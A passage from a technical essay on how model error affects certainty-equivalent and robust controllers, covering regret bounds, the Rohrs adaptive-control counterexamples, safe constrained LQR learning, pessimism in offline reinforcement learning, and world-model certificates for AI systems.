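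The algorithm is certainty equivalence with an initial stabilizing controller to fall back on. The paper proves two upper bounds on expected regret, shown here without constants or dimensions:

| | Regret bound |
|---|---|
| With exploration noise | log² T + √T log T + √m T |
| Without exploration noise | log² T + m² T |

The second bound applies only if the controller can learn all the weights from ordinary operation. In both bounds, the last term grows linearly because the controller cannot remove the model error, which continues to degrade its performance. Halving m reduces this term by about 29% with exploration noise and by 75% without it.

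The weaker dependence on m in the first bound comes partly from the exploration. When the data vary little in some direction, a small unmodeled effect can cause a large error in the estimated weights. The algorithm therefore keeps the variance of the exploration noise at or above a level proportional to √m, and that noise worsens control performance at every step. To set this level, the engineer needs to know m or an upper bound on it.

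Learning all of A and B from scratch gives regret of order √T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the linear term exceeds this after about 1/m steps with exploration and 1/m⁴ steps without it. For m = 0.1, these are 10 and 10,000 steps. The constants can change these figures greatly, but the scaling shows why the slightly wrong model can keep regret lower for much longer when it needs no exploration.

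The paper's simulations of a linearized cart and pole follow this pattern. The full model has 20 unknown entries. A six-parameter model that required exploration had lower regret than the full model at first. With a model error of m = 0.05, its regret soon became higher, but with smaller errors it stayed lower for the whole simulation. A model that needed no exploration started with much lower regret than the full model, even with m between 0.1 and 0.2, but its regret also eventually became higher. The same happened when the basis came from data on five other cart-pole systems, for which m was about 0.20.

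The theorems do not cover these simulations because they require a much smaller m. With exploration, the largest m they allow shrinks at least as fast as ‖P‖⁻²⁴ as ‖P‖ grows, where P is the cost matrix of the initial controller. Doubling ‖P‖ thus reduces the allowed m by a factor of at least 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

The paper suggests estimating the full model in parallel and switching to it once its confidence set is smaller than the bound on m. This might remove the linear term while keeping the early advantage, but the paper leaves the analysis to future work. The switch would help only if the full linear model is correct.

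### The Rohrs counterexamples

By the end of the 1970s, control engineers had proved that several adaptive controllers were stable. The proofs assumed that the designer knew an upper bound on the order of the system, roughly the number of state variables, and how directly the input affects the output. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) cites examples by Egardt, by Rohrs and colleagues, and by Ioannou and Kokotovic in which unmodeled dynamics or certain disturbances made such controllers unstable.

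The best-known examples appear in Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. The controllers they studied continually adjust their gains at a rate proportional to the product of a measured signal and the tracking error. Suppose the signal is b + c sin ωt and the error is A sin(ωt + φ). Their product has an average of ½ A c cos φ, so the gain drifts by about

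½ A c cos φ × t

after time t. A small persistent oscillation can therefore change the gain by any amount if it lasts long enough.

In their simulations, the controller was designed for a system with one state variable. Such a system stays stable under negative feedback of any strength. The simulated system also had two fast, well-damped modes. These barely affect slow signals, but a standard stability calculation shows that they make the loop unstable once the feedback gain exceeds about 17. The gain started at 0.65. With a constant target and a small sinusoidal disturbance, the output appeared to settle, but the gain kept drifting until the loop became unstable. A weaker disturbance only delayed the failure. A sinusoidal target could also cause instability at a frequency where the unmodeled modes turned negative feedback into positive feedback.

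Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not use existing adaptive algorithms with confidence, because every real system has unmodeled fast dynamics and unknown disturbances. Their examples are strong evidence against adapting continually without checking whether the data are informative. With a constant target, the data could determine only one parameter, but the controller was adjusting two. Many pairs of values fitted equally well, so a disturbance could push the controller from one pair to another. The examples are weaker evidence against a certainty-equivalent controller designed once from varied data, because its gain cannot drift.

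*Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) describes the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms and discusses explanations and remedies. According to *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019), researchers originally developed many modified update rules to make adaptive controllers robust to problems such as unmodeled dynamics.

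One remedy is projection, which keeps the adjustable parameters within fixed limits. In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) prove that projection keeps all signals bounded, whatever the target signal, for a class of unmodeled dynamics that includes the Rohrs example. They describe most earlier replies as qualitative or valid only locally. In the simulated system, a limit below 17 would rule out the unstable gains, but choosing that limit requires some knowledge of the fast modes. *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, an MIT thesis, states that usable stability margins for adaptive systems remained an open problem long after the 1980s and proposes a solution for linear systems with a measured state.

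### How much error certainty equivalence can tolerate

Rantzer (2023), in *Linear Quadratic Dual Control*, argues that a well-designed certainty-equivalent controller can tolerate some unmodeled dynamics even while it adapts. Under optimal control, the value xᵀPx falls at each step by at least the cost of that step when there are no disturbances. This decrease leaves room for a controller that is slightly wrong. Rantzer measures how hard the system is to control by a number β, and shows that this room is sufficient if the model error is at most ρ, where

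ρ(ρ + 2) < 1 / (2β²(β² + 1)).

For the running example with equal weights on state and input, β² is about 4.56, so the error must be below about 0.01. This limit is again very conservative, since certainty equivalence with those weights tolerates an error in a of about 0.9 in either direction.

Unmodeled dynamics also affect the estimate, because least squares attributes part of their effect to the state and the input. Rantzer therefore requires enough exploration to keep the data informative and assumes a limit on the unmodeled term. He calls the results "first steps towards a proof" that certainty equivalence can robustly stabilize arbitrarily difficult systems. So certainty equivalence, like robust synthesis, needs outside information about what the model omits.

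Chen, Ghai and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification*, give a complete proof for systems with as many independent inputs as state variables. They allow an unmodeled term of up to h times the size of the state, again measured over the whole history. It can depend on past states in any way, even in the way that does the most harm. Their algorithm tolerates

h ≤ 1 / (12√n),

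where n is the number of state variables. For one variable the limit is about 8%, and for 100 it is 0.8%. It does not depend on how uncertain A and B are initially. A small-gain argument could guarantee only a tolerance that shrinks exponentially with n, because for any adaptive controller the worst-case amplification of disturbances grows exponentially.

The algorithm's final controller is a form of certainty equivalence, since it cancels the estimated dynamics as if the estimate were exact. The algorithm's robustness comes from its experiments. Chen and colleagues avoid ordinary least squares, which can converge to the wrong answer when the unmodeled term depends on the state. Instead, they apply inputs large enough to dominate everything else that affects the state. Even with one state variable, if the engineer knows only that |a| ≤ 2 and 1 ≤ |b| ≤ 2, the algorithm pushes the state to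 at least 37,000 times the assumed total size of the disturbances, which few physical systems could survive.

*Stability of Certainty-Equivalent Adaptive LQR for Linear Systems with Unknown Time-Varying Parameters* (2025) proves stability for a controller that combines certainty equivalence with a simple projected update rule. The proof does not require varied data. It covers linear systems, but the paper also tests the controller on a nonlinear model of a quadrotor. *Certainty-equivalent adaptive MPC for uncertain nonlinear systems* (Kohler, 2026) proves that the accumulated tracking error of a certainty-equivalent planning method grows at most linearly with the energy of the disturbances and noise and with the total change in the parameters.

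*Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (October 2026) proved stability for certainty equivalence with an unmodeled term that can grow in proportion to the measured outputs and inputs, up to a threshold. The paper also considers neural network models. A larger network may approximate the system better, which makes the unmodeled term smaller, but it can also be more sensitive to its inputs, which lowers the threshold. The paper leaves open how these two effects balance for a given network.

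## Safety limits and conservative learned models

In LQR, a slightly wrong controller performs slightly worse than the best one. But many systems also have hard limits, such as the highest temperature a battery can withstand, and a slightly wrong controller can violate those limits. The quadratic law for small model errors does not apply to them.

Suppose a machine's output is θu for an input u, and more output is better, but the output must not exceed 1. The engineer estimates θ as 1, with an error of at most 0.05 either way. The certainty-equivalent input is u = 1. If errors in both directions are equally likely, the true θ is above 1 half the time, and the output then exceeds the limit. With an error of at most 0.0005, the violations would be smaller but just as frequent. The robust input, 1/1.05 ≈ 0.952, keeps the output within the limit for every θ in the interval. It lowers the output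 by about 5% if θ is 1, and this loss is roughly proportional to the error bound.

The quadratic law relies on the LQR cost being flat at the optimum. At the machine's limit, the output is still rising with u, so backing off by a margin m reduces the output by an amount of order m. The margin has to cover the model error, so this loss shrinks only as 1/√N.

The expected loss is still linear in the size of the error in θ when crossing the limit is penalized rather than forbidden. If each unit of output is worth 1, each unit above the limit carries a penalty of 20, and the error in θ is normally distributed with standard deviation s, the best margin is about 1.64s. This leaves a one-in-twenty chance of crossing the limit. Compared with knowing θ exactly, the expected loss is about 2.1s with this margin and 8s with certainty equivalence, so the margin cuts the loss to about a quarter however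 much data the engineer has.

### A state limit in the running example

Let the noise in the running example be +1 or −1 with equal probability, which keeps it bounded with unit variance. If every disturbance has the same sign, the magnitude of the state approaches 1/(1 − L), where L is the fraction of each deviation that remains after one step. For the optimal gain of −0.106, this limit is 17.8. Keeping the state within 10 for every disturbance sequence requires L to be at most 0.9. The fixed gain that meets this requirement at the lowest cost is −0.150, with a cost of 123.7 compared with 112.4 for the optimal gain.

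An engineer who estimates a as 1.04 and treats the estimate as exact would choose a gain of −0.140. With that gain, the state of the true system could reach 11.1. This would take an unlikely run of disturbances in one direction, but the gain still violates a limit that must hold for every disturbance sequence.

If the estimate of a is 1.05 and its error is at most ε, a gain of −(0.150 + ε) satisfies the limit for every possible a. The table compares the extra cost from this margin with the excess cost of certainty equivalence when there is no limit and the estimate is too high by ε.

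| ε | Price of the margin | Excess cost without a limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 0.005 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 0.001 | 0.4 | 0.03 |

The performance loss grows linearly with ε only if the limit affects the best controller. With a limit of 20, the optimal gain meets the limit with some margin. Once ε is below about 0.006, the limit requires no extra feedback, and the loss is again quadratic in ε.

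### Designing for limits from data

In *Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Dean, Tu and colleagues (2018) add limits on the state and input to their robust program. They assume every disturbance is bounded. The largest value the state can reach is then a sum of absolute values of the closed-loop response, so the problem stays convex with the limits added.

Like the program without limits, this program treats model error as an additional disturbance, and it tightens the limits to leave room for that error. Any controller it returns stabilizes the true system and respects the limits, provided the error bounds are correct. In the one-variable example with a fixed gain, this allowance is exact and gives the gain of −(0.150 + ε).

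The theorem on performance again concerns the square root of the average cost. With ζ as in the earlier guarantee for the robust controller, the relative excess is at most about

5.7 (1 + M) ζ + M.

M, the part caused by the limits, is the relative increase in cost when the best controller for the true system has to keep a margin that covers the model error. M is positive for any nonzero error if that controller touches a limit, and zero for small enough errors if it stays clear of them. The first term comes from the same loose argument as the bound without limits, so it does not show that safety adds a cost linear in the error.

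Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated mass moving along a line, with the state limited to [−8, 8] and the input to [−4, 4]. The program that defines M was infeasible for model errors of 0.05 or more. For errors of 0.03 or less, the margin barely reduced performance. In this example, the limits mainly determined how accurate the model had to be for the guarantee to apply.

Limits on the input are easier to handle than limits on the state because the engineer chooses the input and knows it exactly. A certainty-equivalent controller can therefore always respect input limits. *Certainty-Equivalence Model Predictive Control* (2024) gives stability conditions and performance bounds under input limits for a controller that plans a fixed number of steps ahead and replans at every step. The paper leaves limits on the state to future work.

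Esmaeili, Niknejad and Modares (2025), in *Risk-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Control of Stochastic Linear Systems*, point out that existing certainty-equivalent designs made directly from data have guarantees only for the nominal model. Their method uses the data to find a controller that keeps the state in a safe set with high probability, and chooses it to reduce the variance of safety violations. It then mixes this controller with one trained for performance, adjusting a single weight at each step. Requiring only the expected state to be safe would be much weaker, because if the expected next state is exactly at the limit, symmetric noise pushes the actual state over it half the time.

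### Respecting limits while learning

A controller that learns during operation has to stay within the safety limits from the first step, when it has the least data. With unbounded noise and no prior knowledge of the system, any first input would be unsafe for some possible system. The methods below therefore assume either a safe initial controller or a small enough initial range of models.

To learn safely, Dean and colleagues add bounded random noise to the input and treat it as part of the disturbance in the robust program. Tighter safety limits leave room for less noise, which slows learning.

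In *Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees*, Li, Das and colleagues (2021) use what they call robust certainty equivalence. The controller minimizes the cost on the estimated model but tightens the limits in proportion to the model error. The loss per step is linear in that error. In a run of T steps, the algorithm explores for about T^(2/3) steps, which reduces the error to order T^(−1/3). Over the remaining steps, this error adds about T × T^(−1/3) = T^(2/3) to the regret, the same as the exploration. For a million steps, ignoring constants, the algorithm explores for 10,000 steps and has a regret of about 10,000.

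The algorithm turns off the exploration noise after each learning phase because noise of size s also requires an extra margin of order s, which adds regret of order s per step. In ordinary LQR, the same noise adds only order s². If the noise stayed on, the best balance between this added regret and better estimates would give total regret of order T^(3/4).

Switching from one safe controller to another can break a safety limit, because the current state depends on the actions of both. Li and colleagues solve this by changing the controller gradually, through an intermediate controller that is safe under both the old and the new set of plausible models.

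Their regret bound compares the algorithm with the best safe linear controller, which can be a weak standard. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Schiffer and Janson, 2024) considers systems with one state variable and requires the expected next state to stay within limits. If the noise is unbounded, the only safe linear controller is one that cancels the whole deviation at every step. In the running example, its cost is almost ten times the unconstrained optimum. Schiffer and Janson instead compare their algorithms with nonlinear controllers that change the input only when the limit requires it.

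For example, suppose that the expected next state must stay below 3 and the current state is 5. The usual gain of −0.106 gives an input of −0.53, but the limit requires −2.25. If the engineer knows *a* only to within 0.01, the safe input is −2.30. The change from −2.25 to −2.30 adds about 230 to the input penalty for this step, and halving the uncertainty halves this increase.

These corrections also produce useful data. When the limit takes effect, the input is no longer a fixed multiple of the state, so a and b can be estimated separately. Schiffer and Janson call this "free exploration". If the noise is large enough to make the corrections frequent, the model error shrinks as 1/√t without added exploration. A loss linear in this error adds up to regret of order √T, which matches the usual rate for LQR without limits. Without the condition on the noise, they prove a regret bound of order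 T^(2/3).

Schiffer and Janson's second paper under the same title (2025) removes that condition for linear controllers with such corrections. If the safety limit rarely matters, the algorithm explores for about √T steps and then uses certainty equivalence, correcting the input where necessary. At most a fraction of order T^(−1/4) of the steps need a correction, and each correction adds about T^(−1/4) to the regret, so corrections add at most order √T over T steps.

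Both papers cover only one state variable and one input. Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control*, prove regret of order √T for any number of state variables and inputs. They allow Gaussian noise and require each limit to hold with a stated probability at every step. In steady state, this requirement bounds a variance. In the running example with Gaussian noise, the state has a standard deviation of about 3.03 under optimal control, so it is below 5 about 95% of the time.

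The algorithm of Hutchinson and colleagues first looks for the behavior with the lowest cost under any plausible model, an optimistic choice that may be unsafe. It then mixes in enough of a known safe controller's behavior to satisfy the safety limit despite model error. The constants in the guarantee can be large, and the guarantee applies only after a minimum number of steps. Hutchinson and colleagues leave open whether certainty equivalence can also achieve √T regret under such limits.

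### Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning chooses actions using a fixed dataset, with no chance to collect more. Its counterpart to robust synthesis is pessimism, which lowers the estimated value of each action by a penalty that grows with the uncertainty. The plug-in, or greedy, method uses the estimates without this penalty.

Suppose one action has an average reward of 0.70 over 1,000 trials and another has 0.80 over four. The greedy method picks the second. The pessimistic method subtracts a penalty of 1/√n for n trials, which gives 0.67 and 0.30, so it picks the first. Which choice is better depends on whether the second action's average was high by luck.

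Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, studied the general version of this problem, with k actions and n_i observations of action i. They consider rules that pick the action with the highest

average reward + α/√n_i.

A negative α makes the rule pessimistic, zero makes it greedy, and a positive α makes it optimistic. Over a wide range of α, all these rules provably have the lowest possible worst-case loss, up to a logarithmic factor. The least-observed action determines the worst case. Pessimistic rules fail if that action is the best one, and optimistic rules fail if it is bad.

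The three rules can still perform very differently on a particular problem. Pessimism does well when the data contain many observations of at least one good action, and optimism does well when they contain many observations of all the bad actions, which is rarer. If a random half of ten actions have plenty of observations, the upper bound on loss is lower for pessimism than for optimism with probability at least 99.6%. This compares bounds, not actual losses. In simulations, though, Xiao and colleagues found cases where pessimism did better and cases where optimism did, as the bounds predict.

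*Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback* (2022) concludes from this work that pessimism may have no special role in offline optimization, though it is still useful for guarantees relative to a particular policy (a rule for choosing actions). *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves the same worst-case bound on how much data the plug-in and pessimistic methods need for problems with several steps and finitely many states.

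The case for pessimism depends on which policies the data are assumed to cover. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that guarantees for plain optimization require data that cover every policy under consideration, while a pessimistic method can compete with any single policy that the data cover well. *Policy learning "without" overlap* (2022) proves that pessimism is optimal in the worst case over problems in which the data cover the best policy's actions.

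Experienced operators often produce such data. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓ_p Confidence Sets* (2022) gives an example where the best action makes up about half the data and many other actions appear rarely. One of the rare actions can look perfect by luck, and the plug-in rule then selects it. The plug-in rule's expected loss stays above a fixed amount as long as there are at most 2^k observations, where k is the number of actions. The pessimistic rule avoids this because it discounts the rare actions.

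Random inputs avoid this problem in LQR because they provide information about every entry of A and B that matters for control. The advantage of certainty equivalence in LQR does not carry over to a dataset that records only the actions someone usually took.

### Where the quadratic law transfers

The quadratic law also holds for some problems beyond linear control. In *Taming "data-hungry" reinforcement learning?*, Duan and Wainwright (2024) proved that the loss can shrink as 1/n with n samples if small changes in the policy cause only proportionally small changes in future behavior and in the estimated values. Ignoring constants, getting within 0.01 of the optimum takes 100 samples at this rate and 10,000 at a 1/√n rate.

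Duan and Wainwright tested this on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Over the larger sample sizes n, the loss shrank roughly as 1/n, with a 95% confidence interval of −1.08 to −0.91 for the exponent of n. They conclude that pessimism can help find a sufficiently accurate first policy but is unnecessary after that, much like robust synthesis in LQR.

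The argument requires actions that can change gradually. If there are only two actions and the estimated difference between their values is off by ε, the engineer may choose the wrong one whenever the true difference is below ε. The loss can then be as large as ε, because there is no flat optimum to reduce it further.

A penalty for departing from a reference policy makes such choices smooth again. Developers use this penalty when they train language models with reinforcement learning, and its weight β is called the temperature. Suppose the learner can sample any action in any state. According to Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, the plug-in method then needs an amount of data proportional to

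1 / (ε × max(ε, β))

to reach a loss of ε, and no method can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. If ε is smaller than β, halving it takes only twice as much data.

Pessimism can keep this faster rate. Let Z be the total penalty that the pessimistic method's estimates accumulate along the best policy's path. Liu proves that the loss is at most twice the average of min(Z²/β, Z). Small penalties therefore have a quadratic effect on performance, as small shifts of the gain do in LQR.

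The plug-in method can fail, however, if the data come from the reference policy. Liu's example has a single decision, many rarely seen actions and a low temperature. In this example, the plug-in method loses a constant fraction of the achievable value even though the data cover the best policy well. The pessimistic method does not fail in this way. The smooth objective therefore restores the quadratic law only where the data are good enough.

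### Lower cost, a certificate or inaction

A conservative model can lower the expected loss, provide a certificate that a limit will hold, or just prevent the system from doing much. It can have one of these effects without the others. In the machine example, suppose that the penalty for each unit of output above the limit is 2 instead of 20. Exceeding the limit is then as bad as falling short of it by the same amount, and certainty equivalence is the best choice, with an expected loss of 0.8s. The margin of 1.64s more than doubles the loss to 1.7s, but an engineer who has to guarantee the limit would still want it because it reduces the chance of crossing the limit from 50% to 5%.

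A certified controller may not be useful. The input u = 0 keeps the machine within its limit for every θ, and choosing it requires no data. The robust input also approaches zero as the uncertainty grows. If θ could be as high as 10, the robust input would be 0.1, and the machine would lose 90% of its output if θ were actually 1.

Pessimism in offline learning has a similar default. When data are so scarce that every estimate minus its penalty is zero or less, Liu's method returns the reference policy unchanged. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a pessimistic policy avoids regions where the data are uninformative, even if the true value of those regions is high. A good safety record may therefore mean only that the method stays close to what people already did. To find out, an evaluator has to compare the method's performance with the default policy's.

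Applying no input is not always safe either, since some systems, like the running example, are unstable without control. Hutchinson and colleagues use zero input as their safe fallback in the basic setting, but they have to assume that it keeps the system stable and within its limits. If it does not, the engineer needs another controller already known to be safe.

### Certificates for AI systems

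*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of approaches to certifying AI systems. Each uses three components: a world model, which predicts how the environment responds to the system's actions; a safety specification, which defines acceptable behavior; and a verifier, which produces a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or a bound on a probability. The guarantee holds relative to the world model, or to a set or distribution of possible world models. The world model does not have to be complete, and the detail it needs depends on the specification and on where people use the system.

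Constrained LQR has the same structure on a small scale. The set of plausible matrices is the world model, the limits are the specification, and the convex program is the verifier. But the engineer can bound the model error only by assuming that the true system is linear and that its noise satisfies certain conditions. A learned model of a city's traffic or a company's computer network has no comparable bound, and a certificate for a set of models does not cover an environment outside the set. The method of proving safety for every model in a set is easier to apply to AI systems than the statistical results that justify the set.

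In other settings too, searching for the best action under a learned model tends to select actions whose value the model overestimates. The plug-in rule does this when it picks an action that looks good only because of chance errors in the estimated model. A more capable planner can compare more actions, so it is more likely to find one whose value is overestimated. Checking a plan against many plausible models reduces this risk if the models do not all share the same error.

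Requiring a plan to be safe with high probability under a distribution over world models gives a weaker guarantee than requiring it to be safe in every model in a set. If a plan is safe in all of 1,000 randomly sampled models, we can be 95% confident that its probability of being unsafe under that distribution is below about 0.3%. But a system that makes 1,000 independent decisions, each with a 0.3% risk, has a 95% chance of at least one violation. If the distribution gives too little weight to a dangerous possibility, sampling more models from it does not help.

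More recent work aims to measure where a world model is reliable. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn models suited to formal verification, and cites earlier work on learning models with a measurable error. The agent would refine the model and check its own behavior against it as it gains experience. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) develops certificates for individual state transitions, which identify where an agent's behavior gives evidence that its internal model is reliable. These local certificates suit data that cover some situations much better than others.

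*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews 163 works and concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety. Errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning, execution and later updates, and they can persist once an update has incorporated them. Linear control supports this conclusion even when the only errors are in the model, since a large error can be harmless, as in the chemical reactor simulations, and a tiny one can make the system unstable, as in the Doyle-type example. An evaluator therefore has to test the decisions a system makes with a world model to judge whether the model is safe to act on.
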